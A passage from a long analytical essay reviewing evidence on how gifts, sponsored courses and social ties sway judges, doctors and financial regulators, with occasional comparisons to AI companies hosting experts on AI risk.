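The result on the agencies matters most for policy, but it is less reliable than the table suggests. In the main analysis, judges were already moving against the agencies in the three years before they attended, though this trend disappears in several variants. The size of the effect is also hard to believe, because the paper's summary statistics show judges voting against these agencies 87% of the time on average, and adding 16 points would take the average judge past 100%. If the 87% figure is right, the true effect is probably towards the lower end of the range. The effect also holds only when every judge is given equal weight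 in each year, and not when every case counts equally. In its favour, an increase of about ten points remains when the researchers add the judges who never attended.

The 30-point rise in conservative votes is based on only 800 votes, and the estimate over all years is five points. Ash and colleagues use the smaller number to compare the course with other attempts at persuasion. Before attending, judges voted conservatively in 46% of economics cases, leaving 54% in which their votes could become conservative. Dividing five by 54 gives a "persuasion rate" of 9%, close to the 11.6% that earlier researchers estimated for Fox News and Republican voting. By a similar calculation, the courses could explain a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. But the five-point estimate has a standard error of seven points, so the data are also consistent with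 no effect.

Judges sent more defendants to prison after the course, even though it did not emphasise criminal law. The increase was eight points for non-drug crimes and about five for drug crimes. Economists might recommend harsher sentences to deter crime, or fewer prison terms because prison is expensive, and Ash and colleagues did not predict which view judges would adopt. They connect the smaller increase for drug crimes to lecturers like Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs, but the difference between the two increases is well within the margin of error.

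The researchers had only about 100 cases on antitrust, the subject Manne had used to raise money, and their results were mostly noise. Their 2022 working paper listed laxer antitrust enforcement among the course's effects, but the accepted version describes those estimates as mostly null.

### Did the judges learn something true?

Attendance was voluntary, so a judge who had begun to sympathise with business might have applied for that reason. Ash and colleagues reply that the centre did not pick individual judges, and that a judge whose views had suddenly changed could not count on a place that year. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend, but party did not predict when they went. Before the course, judges who would attend soon also wrote and voted much like those who would attend later.

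This reply is good for the period when the course was full, but weaker for sentencing, because the sentencing data begin in 1992, after the waiting lists had ended. The authors also accept that they cannot fully rule out that judges' votes against agencies were already changing before they enrolled.

A judge may also have changed for good reasons. District judge Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy, but he said the course had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. Few people would call that corruption. Ash and colleagues point out that the course stayed within the bounds of the economics discipline, and that whether the rulings got better depends on one's view of the economics.

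Evidence on the quality of the judges' work is mixed. A 2011 study by Baye and Wright found that losing parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. But other judges did not cite attendees' opinions more often after the course. Attendees also did not use more statistical language, and may have used less, so they seem to have learned economic concepts but not the tools for testing them.

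Learning and influence can also happen together. Ash and colleagues draw on a theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which someone with a stake in a decision commits to a method of investigation and reports the results honestly. Suppose a judge reviews 100 regulations. She believes 30 of them do more harm than good, but she can't tell which, so she upholds them all and makes 30 mistakes. An industry sponsor then teaches her a method that flags all 30 harmful regulations and 25 useful ones. She knows exactly how reliable the method is. Because a flagged regulation is more likely than not to be harmful, she strikes down all 55 and makes only 25 mistakes. The training has made her more accurate, and it has also helped the sponsor, who wanted as many regulations struck down as possible.

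Nobody in this example lies, and the judge is right to listen. The sponsor gains by choosing which method she learns, since a different one might have flagged fewer useful regulations. Manne's course left similar room to choose what was taught. It invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones, but George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that the liberals had to stick to topics quite unfamiliar to them. He said that a liberal teaching supply and demand is "hardly dangerous".

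The organisers also described the effects differently to different audiences. Henry Butler, a former director, said he used to tell judges leaving the course that few of their cases should come out differently. The centre's 1982 annual report quoted an appeals judge who said that half his recent cases had depended at least partly on an issue the course had made him better able to decide.

### Antitrust seminars with technology money

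Manne's centre is now at George Mason University in Virginia, whose law school also houses the Global Antitrust Institute. The institute teaches economics to the officials and judges who enforce competition law. In 2019 it took about 30 foreign officials to a beachfront hotel in Huntington Beach, California, for a week of classes that ended with $110-a-plate steak dinners. Daisuke Wakabayashi of the New York Times described the trip in *Big Tech Funds a Think Tank Pushing for Fewer Rules* (2020). Google, Amazon and Qualcomm supplied much of the institute's funding, and its budget that year was $2.1 million. Some of the guests' agencies were scrutinising those companies. Critics and past participants told him the message of such events was to leave companies alone. The institute had also asked Brazil's top antitrust regulator to recruit judges, with offers of business-class flights.

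The Global Antitrust Institute has continued to host judges. The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) reports that nearly 60 US federal judges had attended the institute's seminars and others at the law school in recent years. Many of them now oversee major antitrust cases. One judge's *Privately Funded Seminar Disclosure Report* (2022) covers a week on Maui, Hawaii, with sessions on supply and demand and on competition in digital markets. The institute says its courses have reached more than 250 foreign judges and 230 enforcement officials.

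No study appears to have measured how these seminars affect the people who attend. Wakabayashi called the impact difficult to determine, though he noted that a Brazilian tribunal had dismissed three investigations of Google in 2019 for lack of evidence. The dismissals are very weak evidence that the seminars had an effect, since the cases may have lacked evidence as the tribunal said, and Brazil was investigating Google again by the following year.

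The method that worked for Manne's courses would be hard to use on foreign officials, who decide few cases, do not receive them at random, and may attend because the institute sought them out. It suits the American judges better, because courts assign their cases largely at random and their disclosure reports give the seminar dates. But there are fewer than 60 of these judges, and Ash and colleagues could not get a clear answer on antitrust even with two decades of attendance records.

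### Hospitality, teaching and fellow guests

None of the studies of trips and courses varied one part of an event at a time, so they don't show which part changes minds. Orlowski and Wateska's study and the other studies of sponsored medical events measured the effect of each event as a whole. To separate the parts, researchers could have the same lecturers teach at a beach hotel and in an office building, or run the same course with different mixes of guests.

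The Manne study comes closest to separating the effect of the teaching from that of the hospitality. After the course, the language of judges' written opinions moved closer to that of economics but not to that of law journals in general, and their votes changed mainly in economics cases. Gratitude for the hospitality is unlikely to explain the change in language.

Information can also change officials' decisions without a stay at a resort. Ash and colleagues cite an experiment by Hjort and others (2021), who randomly chose which Brazilian mayors would hear the results of policy research. Those mayors changed both their beliefs and their policies. *The Debate on Influencing Doctors' Decisions* links the effect of sales visits and symposium meetings on doctors to how well a drug works and what side effects it has, which suggests that hospitality is not the only influence.

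No comparable evidence isolates the effect of the hospitality. All the judges in the main comparison eventually got the same kind of trip, so that comparison can't show what the hospitality added to the course. A more direct test would compare how often attendees ruled for the course's donors with how often they ruled for similar companies that had given nothing. Ash and colleagues leave open whether the donors got a return on their money.

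The hotel may also have mattered mainly because it persuaded judges to attend. If few judges would have given up two or three weeks for lectures in an office building, and few would have changed their rulings after a holiday without lectures, then the effect depended on both the hotel and the lectures and can't be divided between them. A short tour for congressional staff offers far less teaching than Manne's course did, so the judges' results are weak evidence of its likely effect.

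Researchers know least about how guests influence one another. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that judges used more economic language after working with colleagues who had taken the course. The accepted version finds little sign of this, even among judges who sat on the same three-person panel. In the blood-thinner study, by contrast, payments to some doctors changed what their colleagues prescribed. But both findings concern colleagues back at work rather than people who shared a classroom and a hotel for weeks. First-come admission must have given some classes more conservative judges than others, partly by luck, so comparing those classes could show whether classmates influenced one another.

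After the course, the centre often mailed the judges material and invited them to further events, and some took its advanced courses. Republican appointees who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. Some of the change in the years after the course may therefore have come from these later contacts.

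## Why would a small favour sway someone who means to be impartial?

Drug representatives bring lunch when they give a sales talk, and Manne's judges stayed at a beach hotel while they studied economics for weeks, so neither case shows the effect of a favour by itself. A laboratory experiment can, because the experimenter can give a favour that comes with no information and no prospect of another favour.

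### A gift with an obvious purpose

Reciprocity is the habit of returning favours, including ones nobody asked for. It usually helps people cooperate, but a purchasing manager who returns a supplier's favour does so with the employer's money. Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) used a game to study this problem in *You Owe Me*.

Students in Munich played in groups of four: two producers, a client and a decision maker. Each producer offered a lottery with two equally likely prizes, and the decision maker chose one of the lotteries for the client. She earned 20 tokens whichever she chose, and her instructions were to act in the client's best interest. The producer whose lottery she chose earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing.

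Before the decision maker chose a lottery, one producer received an extra token, which he could keep or pass on to her. If he passed it on, she got two tokens. He had to decide before he knew how good his lottery was, so the gift could not signal quality. The players were anonymous and changed partners after each of the 20 rounds. The producers never found out which lottery she had chosen, so she could not hope to earn more gifts by returning the favour.

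In a version without gifts, decision makers chose this producer's lottery 34% of the time, because it was more often the worse of the two. When he gave them a gift, they chose it 68% of the time. In some rounds his lottery was clearly worse, paying 5 or 15 tokens, for example, while his rival's paid 13 or 19. Decision makers who had received his gift still chose it in 49% of these rounds, compared with less than 10% in the version without gifts.

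When the producer kept the token, decision makers chose his lottery only 21% of the time. Even when his lottery was the better one, they chose it 56% of the time, down from 92% in the version without gifts. If experts on AI risk came to expect hospitality, a company that offered none might similarly lose favour with them, though no study appears to have tested this.

Almost all the recipients strongly agreed that the giver wanted to influence them, and most disagreed that he was being nice. The givers said much the same about themselves. Of the 24 decision makers, 15 admitted that the gifts had strongly affected their choices. Two-thirds of those 15 said they liked the giver better than his rival, about half thought he deserved the sale, and only a fifth felt obliged to buy. Liking the giver seems to have mattered more than feeling indebted to him.

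When decision makers chose a lottery for themselves rather than for a client, the gift had a smaller effect, and fewer than 5% took the giver's lottery when it was much worse.

The final paper, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), reports a larger set of experiments, with 740 students according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017). With twice as many decisions, the average effect of the gift fell from 34 percentage points to 29, and its effect on choices of the plainly worse lottery fell from about 40 points to 27. Both effects are still large, but they come from the same two researchers and the same student population. The online appendix also covers a version with much higher stakes for the client. Its estimates imply that recipients hardly ever chose the giver's lottery when it was worth 16 tokens less than the rival's.

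Standard economic theories of generosity don't predict any of this. One producer gains exactly what the other loses, so a decision maker who cares about everyone equally should simply do what is best for the client. Theories in which people repay kindness fail too, because the recipients didn't think the gift was kind. Malmendier and Schmidt propose that a gift makes the recipient care more about the giver's earnings. Suppose she starts out caring equally about the client and both producers, and the gift multiplies her concern for the giver by *k*. Choosing his lottery gives him 16 tokens, costs his rival 16 and costs the client some amount *d*. She favours him if

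*16k > 16 + d, or equivalently k > 1 + d/16*

If favouring the giver loses the client six tokens, the decision-maker has to care only 38% more about the giver than about the others to do it. If the client loses 16, she has to care twice as much. The threshold is higher when she bears the loss herself. If she cares a quarter as much about other people as about herself, she has to care 2.5 times as much about the giver as about the others to accept a loss of six tokens. The model fits the results well, but it was designed to fit them. It shows that she can favour the giver and still care about the client.

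### Toothpaste for shopkeepers

Students playing for tokens may not behave like professionals. Maréchal and Thöni (2018), in *Hidden Persuaders*, tested reciprocity in 220 sales visits to Swiss drugstores and pharmacies. In visits chosen at random, the sales representative began by handing over six tubes of toothpaste, worth about ten francs in total. The buyers did not know they were in an experiment.

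Average revenue more than doubled when the buyer got the toothpaste. Part of the difference was luck, because the group without gifts happened to include more of the least promising customers. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated that the gift added 58 francs per visit.

The gift raised store managers' average orders from 61 francs to 271 and had no effect on other staff. At first meetings it seemed to lower average revenue, which was 11 francs with the gift and 24 without. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons they could have made. Most of the managers owned their shops, so they were spending their own money. The experiment is good evidence that experienced buyers return small favours, but it doesn't test whether they would do so with someone else's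 money.

Evidence from other workplaces is mixed. Maréchal and Thöni cite one field experiment in which workers responded more strongly to non-cash gifts than to cash, and another in which non-cash gifts did not raise productivity. They also cite Currie and others (2013), who found that doctors in Chinese hospitals prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics to patients who gave them a gift. Reciprocity can therefore improve a professional's work when the giver wants good work.

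### Finding the convenient conclusion fair

Professional decisions usually leave much more room for excuses than the Munich lotteries, where one lottery was often plainly better. In *A Social Science Perspective on Gifts to Physicians From Industry* (2003), Dana and Loewenstein used *self-serving bias*, the tendency to find the conclusion that suits you fair or correct, to explain how honest doctors come to favour a company. They argued that people who stand to gain from a conclusion weigh the evidence unevenly without meaning to. A doctor might accept a favourable trial at once but search an unfavourable one for flaws. Because she doesn't notice she is doing this, she can sincerely say she was objective.

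An earlier experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and others (1995) tested when the bias forms. Pairs of students read the same file on a road accident and then negotiated a settlement, one as the injured motorcyclist and the other as the driver he was suing. When the students learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Both groups had the same incentives while they bargained, so the difference must have come from how they read the file.

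UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* describes an experiment that found a similar effect in practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose ethics require them to be impartial. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate sexually violent offenders as more likely to reoffend than did those who believed they were working for the defence. But being paid by one side in a trial is a much stronger tie than accepting lunch.

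A pen or a sandwich gives the recipient little stake in any conclusion, so self-serving bias alone doesn't explain why it would matter. Reciprocity can supply the missing motive. The gift makes the recipient a little fonder of the giver, and she then reads the evidence in a biased way that gives her a respectable reason to favour him. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested the two steps together.

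If Dana and Loewenstein are right, limits on gift size will work less well than intended. According to Maréchal and Thöni, more than half of US states had such limits for legislators in 2014, from $10 a year in Arizona to $500 in Texas. These limits assume that a professional might sell her judgment for a holiday but not for a sandwich. But if a doctor can be swayed without meaning to sell her judgment, there is no value below which a gift is sure to be safe. Katz, Caplan and Merz made a similar case against value limits in *All Gifts Large and Small* (2003), arguing that gifts of negligible value can influence people who don't realise it.

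Appeals to integrity will probably also achieve less than hoped, because they work on people who know they are doing wrong. A conscientious doctor who examines her motives will find no wish to please a drug company, so she will carry on as before.

Malmendier and Schmidt tested the effect of size by tripling the gift. Recipients were 22% less likely to favour the giver than with the small gift, according to the AEA summary. They may have come to expect the large gift, since producers passed it on 92% of the time. A large gift is also more blatant, which may have put them on their guard. But the difference is only borderline significant, and DeJong and colleagues found that doctors who had costlier meals prescribed more of the promoted drug. Small gifts fairly clearly can work, but the evidence that they work better than large ones is much weaker.

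### Noticing the bias in other people

The *bias blind spot* is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. A common explanation is that people judge others by their circumstances and themselves by their intentions. Someone may suspect that a free trip to a resort swayed a colleague, yet trust their own judgement after a similar trip because they sincerely meant to stay objective.

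The usual example is *Of principles and pens* (2001), in which Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee surveyed trainee doctors at a university hospital programme. Of the 105 who replied, 61% said that drug promotion did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors. The campaign group Public Citizen reported the reverse percentages, saying that 39% saw an influence on themselves and 84% saw one on other doctors. Both figures are shares of the trainees, so the second doesn't mean that the average trainee thought companies had swayed 84% of her colleagues.

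This gap is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it looks, because both answers could be right. If promotion influenced 39% of doctors, every trainee could truthfully say it influenced other doctors.

Thirteen trainees in the survey thought it inappropriate to accept lunches at conferences and 18 thought the same about pens, but all of them had accepted the gift they thought inappropriate. The trainees judged gifts mainly by price. The typical trainee approved of all the inexpensive items but only 60% of the expensive ones, and whether a gift was educational made little difference. Dennis Murray of the magazine *Medical Economics* reported that 71% of practising doctors in its 2002 ethics survey did not think gifts, trips and hospitality made them less objective.

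Malmendier and Schmidt used a better test, because they could compare beliefs with actual choices. They paid student decision makers for accurate estimates of how often they themselves had chosen the lottery their client preferred. The average estimate was 64.0%, and the true figure was 63.9%. But the students underestimated how often the other decision makers had done so, guessing 57.9% on average.

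Still, professionals can't necessarily trust their own impressions of whether they've been influenced. The students had just made 20 choices, and in many of them the better lottery was obvious. In the German study, how influenced doctors felt had no clear link to what they prescribed. Experts on AI risk are more like the doctors, because they can't check their judgments against a known right answer.

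### Paintings beside a sponsor's logo

A guest may praise a host only out of politeness, so a favour can change what people say or choose without changing what they prefer. Harvey and colleagues tried to measure preference itself in *Monetary Favors and Their Influence on Neural Responses and Revealed Preference* (2010). Participants learned which company had sponsored the experiment, then rated paintings shown next to company logos. They liked the paintings next to the sponsor's logo more, even though a high rating did nothing to repay the sponsor. They showed a bias even when the company had only offered to sponsor the experiment.

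The size of the bias was also related to activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps assign value to things. This makes it less likely that participants were just being polite, but it doesn't prove that their taste had changed. They gave up nothing by giving a rating, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Expertise appears to have protected people in this task. In *Domain expertise insulates against judgment bias by monetary favors* (2011), Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with art experts and found that sponsorship did not bias their valuations. In other studies, doctors and forensic psychologists showed bias despite their expertise. One possible reason is that an art expert has seen thousands of paintings and can rely on settled taste, whereas a doctor considering a new drug has little experience of it. If so, expertise would give less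 protection in judging an AI system unlike any before it, though nobody has run the comparison that would confirm this.

A logo may also affect people even when they have received no favour. Murawski, Harris and colleagues (2012), in *Led into Temptation?*, flashed brand logos too briefly for participants to notice and found that the participants then leaned towards smaller, more immediate payments. Many well-known findings about unconscious cues have failed in later replications, so this result should be treated with caution. But it raises the possibility that some of the sponsorship effect came from associating a logo with money rather than from gratitude.

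### Familiarity, and the distance from the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, familiarity is an obvious alternative explanation. A doctor who hears a drug's name every month may think of it first, whatever she feels about the lunches. Familiarity can't explain the Munich result, because the players were strangers and the gift revealed nothing about the lottery. It is also unlikely to explain the Swiss results, because the representatives offered the same products with and without the gift, and buyers ordered during the visit, before they could try the toothpaste. Familiarity therefore can't account for all of the effect of gifts, though it may account for a good part of the effect of company visits in medicine. It may also help gifts work, if their poor results at first meetings were not due to chance.

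The size of the effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in professional life. A gift raised the giver's share of choices by 29 percentage points in Munich, while the first meals from a drug company raised the number of patients on its drug by about 2%. The two-token gift was a tenth of the decision maker's pay for that round, far more than a $16 lunch is to a doctor. The students couldn't refuse the gift, and they had no professional reputation to protect. Malmendier and Schmidt also let only one producer give a gift, because two gifts might have cancelled each other out.

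Other differences would make the effect in the laboratory smaller than the effect of real hospitality. A real host can present arguments, offer further invitations, and give guests status and a sense of belonging, none of which was possible in the game.

In another version of the game, the client could give decision makers a reason to care about the outcome by offering them a tenth of the winnings. When the client made this offer, a gift no longer made decision makers more likely to choose the plainly worse lottery. When the client could have made the offer but didn't, decision makers with a gift chose that lottery two-thirds of the time, more often than in the original game. Experts on AI risk rarely have a comparable stake in being right, because it may take decades to find out who was right.

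## How can regulators come to share the industry's outlook without being bribed?

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, US bank regulators repeatedly made decisions that suited the banks. The economics publication ProMarket noted in 2016 that there was no evidence the industry had paid them to do so, and that they seemed to believe they were serving the public. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak tried to explain how this could happen.

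One of his cases began in 1992, when a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank, alleging that its credit card late fees broke state law. During the case, the main regulator of national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this left Citibank bound only by the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its card business for the state's favourable regulations. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

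The regulator had a respectable argument, since credit may become cheaper if banks don't have to follow fifty different sets of fee rules. Kwak asked why regulators so often found such arguments convincing when so many other people disputed them. In 2003 the regulator received more than 2,700 comment letters on two proposals to override more state laws. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the proposals, but the regulator kept the core of them.

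His answer is cultural capture, the influence of shared identity, status and relationships. He doesn't claim that money was irrelevant. The Office of Thrift Supervision, for example, collected fees from the institutions it supervised and seems to have courted them with lax regulation.

Other writers speak of *cognitive capture*. In 2008, the economist Willem Buiter used "cognitive regulatory capture" for officials who absorb an industry's aims and its view of reality "as if by osmosis". Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, used the term for supervisors who solve problems together with a bank when they should be enforcing the rules. Both describe how captured regulators think and behave, while Kwak's three mechanisms are meant to explain how regulators become captured.

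### Identity

People treat members of their own group better even when the group is almost meaningless. In experiments Kwak cites, strangers sorted into groups at random or by a trivial trait gave more money to members of their own group, trusted them more and punished them less. Swiss army officers in training similarly trusted members of their own platoon more than officers from other platoons, although the platoons had been assigned at random. People also get some satisfaction from acting as they think a member of their group should.

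A regulator might favor banks because she sees bankers or their lobbyists as people like her and trusts what they tell her. Her view of her own job matters too. Suppose two regulators both want to help ordinary borrowers, but one sees herself as a steward of efficient markets and the other as a defender of the less powerful. The first will find it easier to believe that lifting state limits on late fees makes credit cheaper.

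Kwak argues that in finance, both kinds of identification favoured the banks. Regulators and lobbyists were often the same people at different points in their careers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists. Until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, no agency's main task was to protect consumers, so the people who cared most about consumers rarely became bank regulators.

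Kwak tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up the new bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and then named the bank regulator they worked for. Regulators station teams inside the largest institutions, so the examiner may only have meant that they worked in the same building. Kwak gives no source for the story, which takes place after the crisis.

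Identity can also work against an industry. People often join the Environmental Protection Agency because they want to protect the environment, and Kwak thinks this helps explain why observers often cite it as an agency that industry has not captured.

### Status

Experiments have found that people are more likely to copy someone of high status than someone of low status. Status also affects the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. In one version, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and the stars received better offers. Kwak also cites a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others, although skill at hunting turtles is little evidence of skill in public affairs. Status is especially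 influential on subjects that people find hard to learn about for themselves.

Bankers had status because they were rich, and films and novels had made their work glamorous. At one point, financial firms hired 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work.

Banks also had famous economists on their side. The old rules for how much capital a bank must hold against losses treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which was widely known to be wrong. The alternative was to use statistical models of how much a bank might lose. These models had little testing in practice, but the economists supported them, and regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had to decide whom to trust.

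Kwak accepts that distinguished economists' endorsement may be good evidence for a theory. But he thinks that agreeing with them also made regulators feel sophisticated, which isn't evidence for the theory. An outsider can't easily tell which of these influenced a particular regulator.

Critics with high academic status could also fail to change policy. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, criticised him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy.

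### Relationships

It is harder to act against people you know and expect to meet again. Kwak cites a study in which supermarket cashiers worked faster or slower depending on the pace of colleagues who could see them from behind. This did not happen when their shifts rarely overlapped. The cashiers apparently cared what their colleagues thought of them, but only if they would see each other often.

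Steve Randy Waldman, who blogs about finance, described a milder version of this after meeting senior officials at the US Treasury in November 2009. He felt flattered and grateful, and he left more sympathetic to the officials than when he arrived. "I have been corrupted, a little," he wrote. Kwak went to a similar briefing four months later and reports that the Treasury paid nobody's expenses and that the only material benefit was cookies.

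Waldman's hosts were government officials, not bankers, so his story illustrates the mechanism but not how banks used it. The meeting resembles one where an AI company invites writers to meet its leaders, because the main attraction is the conversation. But Waldman is describing only his own feelings, and he may have learned something in the meeting that justified more sympathy.

Consumer groups could also get to know regulators, but they seldom have enough staff to meet them month after month. Hundreds of organisations campaigned for financial reform while Congress was debating it. In early 2011, after agencies had begun writing the detailed rules, Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, referred to 475 meetings over the previous five months. He thought that more than 90% had probably been with large institutions or corporations. Such an imbalance could sway an agency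 even if nobody made friends, because its staff would mostly hear one side's arguments.

### Where the influence should be strongest

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when:

- regulators and industry representatives are similar kinds of people;
- the industry has a social purpose that regulators can identify with;
- the industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status;
- regulators and the industry have many social connections;
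- the issues are technically complex, and it isn't clear who would benefit from each policy.

Complexity matters because a regulator who can't judge the arguments has to rely on her trust in the people making them. Kwak also suggests that industries use cultural influence more when the law prevents them from offering money. If so, a ban on gifts might lead companies to put more effort into friendship and prestige, though he offers no evidence that this happens.

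People have always cared about groups, status and friends, so these mechanisms alone can't explain why regulation loosened when it did. Kwak argues that conditions became more favourable to them as financial products grew more complex, the industry spent more on lobbying, and bankers' pay pulled further ahead of regulators' salaries. He told ProMarket in 2016 that cultural capture had probably weakened since the crisis, as people became more cynical about finance. That fits his theory, but the crisis also gave regulators strong evidence that the banks had been wrong, so even impartial regulators should have changed their minds.

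In the same interview he said that technology met two of his conditions, because people saw the industry as the future and its work was highly technical. He added that technology companies often face powerful opponents, such as the telecom companies in the net neutrality dispute, whereas the housing boom had almost none. AI meets the same two conditions, and some of the AI policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed were worried about cultural capture. AI companies face more organised opposition on some issues than on others.

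### Captured, or simply persuaded?

Kwak takes seriously the possibility that regulators listened to the arguments for deregulation and found them good. Academic finance, at least in its popular form, appeared to support free markets, and well-funded think tanks promoted the same view. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards also appointed officials who had wanted to loosen the rules long before they arrived in Washington, so selection rather than influence would explain those officials' views.

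Carpenter and Moss, who edited the book in which Kwak's chapter appeared, would want proof that the industry's own actions had turned policy against the public interest. Kwak concedes that, for much of bank deregulation, it is hard to prove even that the policy went against the public interest. Many of the policies had a plausible justification at the time, even though they look terrible after the financial crisis. Some decisions are harder to defend, such as the Office of Thrift Supervision letting the lender IndyMac backdate new capital so that it looked stronger than it was. Even when a decision clearly helped an industry, the industry may not have caused it. In the Smiley case, the regulator might have classed late fees as interest simply because it read the statute that way.

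For these reasons, Kwak does not treat cultural capture as capture in the strict sense. It can lead to capture, but it can also tip the balance between two defensible policies. This claim is more modest and even harder to test, because the regulator will always have a respectable reason for her choice. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak wrote, "I completely concede the identification problem," meaning that researchers can't isolate the effect of one cause when several could each have produced a decision.

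Kwak thought the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investment laws, had provided a clear example of regulators sharing the industry's outlook. In 2010 the SEC charged Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called Abacus. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, had wanted to pursue senior executives as well, but his colleagues disagreed. The head of the investigating team explained his approach in an email that described defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak thought the email showed that its writer saw bankers as people like himself.

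The email is good evidence of sympathy but not of its source. Kwak also admits that he can't judge whether the SEC could have won the broader case. If the SEC would have lost, going after only the easier target was reasonable, regardless of how the lawyers felt about bankers.

Kwak argues that ignoring cultural capture because it is hard to prove would leave agencies protected against bribery but not against subtler influence. This is a good reason to take precautions but a poor one to accuse a particular official, because the concept is loose enough to fit almost any regulator whose decisions a critic dislikes.

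### A survey of Dutch supervisors

In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) tried to measure the identity part of the theory. They analysed 254 anonymous survey responses from supervisors at the two Dutch financial authorities: the central bank, which monitors the health of financial institutions, and the Authority for the Financial Markets, which monitors their conduct. Both researchers worked at the central bank.

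The supervisors rated six statements about the financial sector from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". The average score was 3.2, so the typical supervisor did not identify strongly with the sector. Four other statements, which measured how much they identified with being a supervisor, averaged 4.5.

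Supervisors who had worked in finance longer identified with the sector more (standardised β = 0.18). In this sample, 6.4 more years in finance went with a score about 0.18 points higher on the seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the years in finance may not have caused it, since people who like the sector may stay in it longer.

In the researchers' results, supervisors who had worked longer at their authority also identified more with the financial sector (β = 0.14), after allowing for their previous years in finance. This fits Kwak's theory if years of supervising banks make people feel closer to them. Veltrop and de Haan write that they found no such effect, although their table marks it as statistically significant. The evidence is weak either way, because the simple correlation was not significant and supervisors who disliked the sector may have left sooner.

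To measure performance, the researchers asked the supervisors how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The supervisors predicted high ratings, averaging 6.1 out of 7. These predictions correlated only weakly (0.17) with the supervisors' formal yearly evaluations, which they also reported themselves.

Supervisors' identification with the sector had almost no correlation with how they rated their own performance (−0.05). But among supervisors with equally strong professional identities, those who identified more with the sector rated their performance slightly lower (β = −0.17), by about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale for each standard deviation of identification. The simple correlation hid this link because supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, and those who identified with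 their profession rated themselves higher.

The link was also weaker among supervisors with a strong professional identity. In the full model, the change in performance that goes with one standard deviation more identification with the sector is

*−0.20 + 0.17P*

where *P* is how far the supervisor's professional identity is above the average, again in standard deviations. For someone one standard deviation below the average, the result is −0.37. For someone one above, it is −0.03, or practically nothing.

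Veltrop and de Haan conclude that authorities could protect their staff from capture by strengthening their professional identity, for example through courses and professional groups. This is a sensible idea to test, but their survey didn't test it because nobody tried to change the supervisors' identities. People who are confident in their work may also both value the profession more and rate themselves more highly.

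The survey also did not measure whether supervisors were lenient toward banks. A supervisor can complete every assigned duty and still be lenient, and a boss who shares the industry's outlook may think highly of her. The estimated path from a career in finance to worse performance is also tiny. Multiplying its two links (0.18 × −0.17) gives about −0.03 standard deviations for 6.4 more years in finance, or a fiftieth of a point on the performance scale.

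Veltrop and de Haan cite a 1986 study by Cohen of actual decisions by the US Federal Communications Commission from 1955 to 1974. It found that commissioners who had worked in the industry were more supportive of its interests. But presidents choose the commissioners, and a president who wanted a lenient commission could have picked people from the industry for that reason.

### Deference at the New York Fed

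The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest US banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to work out what the New York Fed should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight senior New York Fed officers and could question anyone. His report was confidential, but a commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

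Beim found that staff deferred too much to their bosses and that the whole organisation deferred too much to the banks. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to ProPublica, senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

Beim later told a Senate subcommittee that he had found a great deal of "weak" capture, meaning that regulators did not strictly enforce the rules (*Testimony of David O. Beim*, 2014). (Carpenter and Moss use the term differently.) He said he had found no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

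The report recommended that the New York Fed hire examiners who were willing to speak up. In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had helped banks comply with regulations for more than 13 years, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. What she saw worried her, so she bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

In January 2012 Segarra's team examined a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to temporarily hold some shares it owned. Santander could then report that it had met its capital requirement early. Michael Silva, who led the team, called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to make Goldman nervous. Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. When the team met with Goldman, an executive said the clause was only for Goldman's own benefit, and the regulators moved on.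 Afterwards one examiner worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

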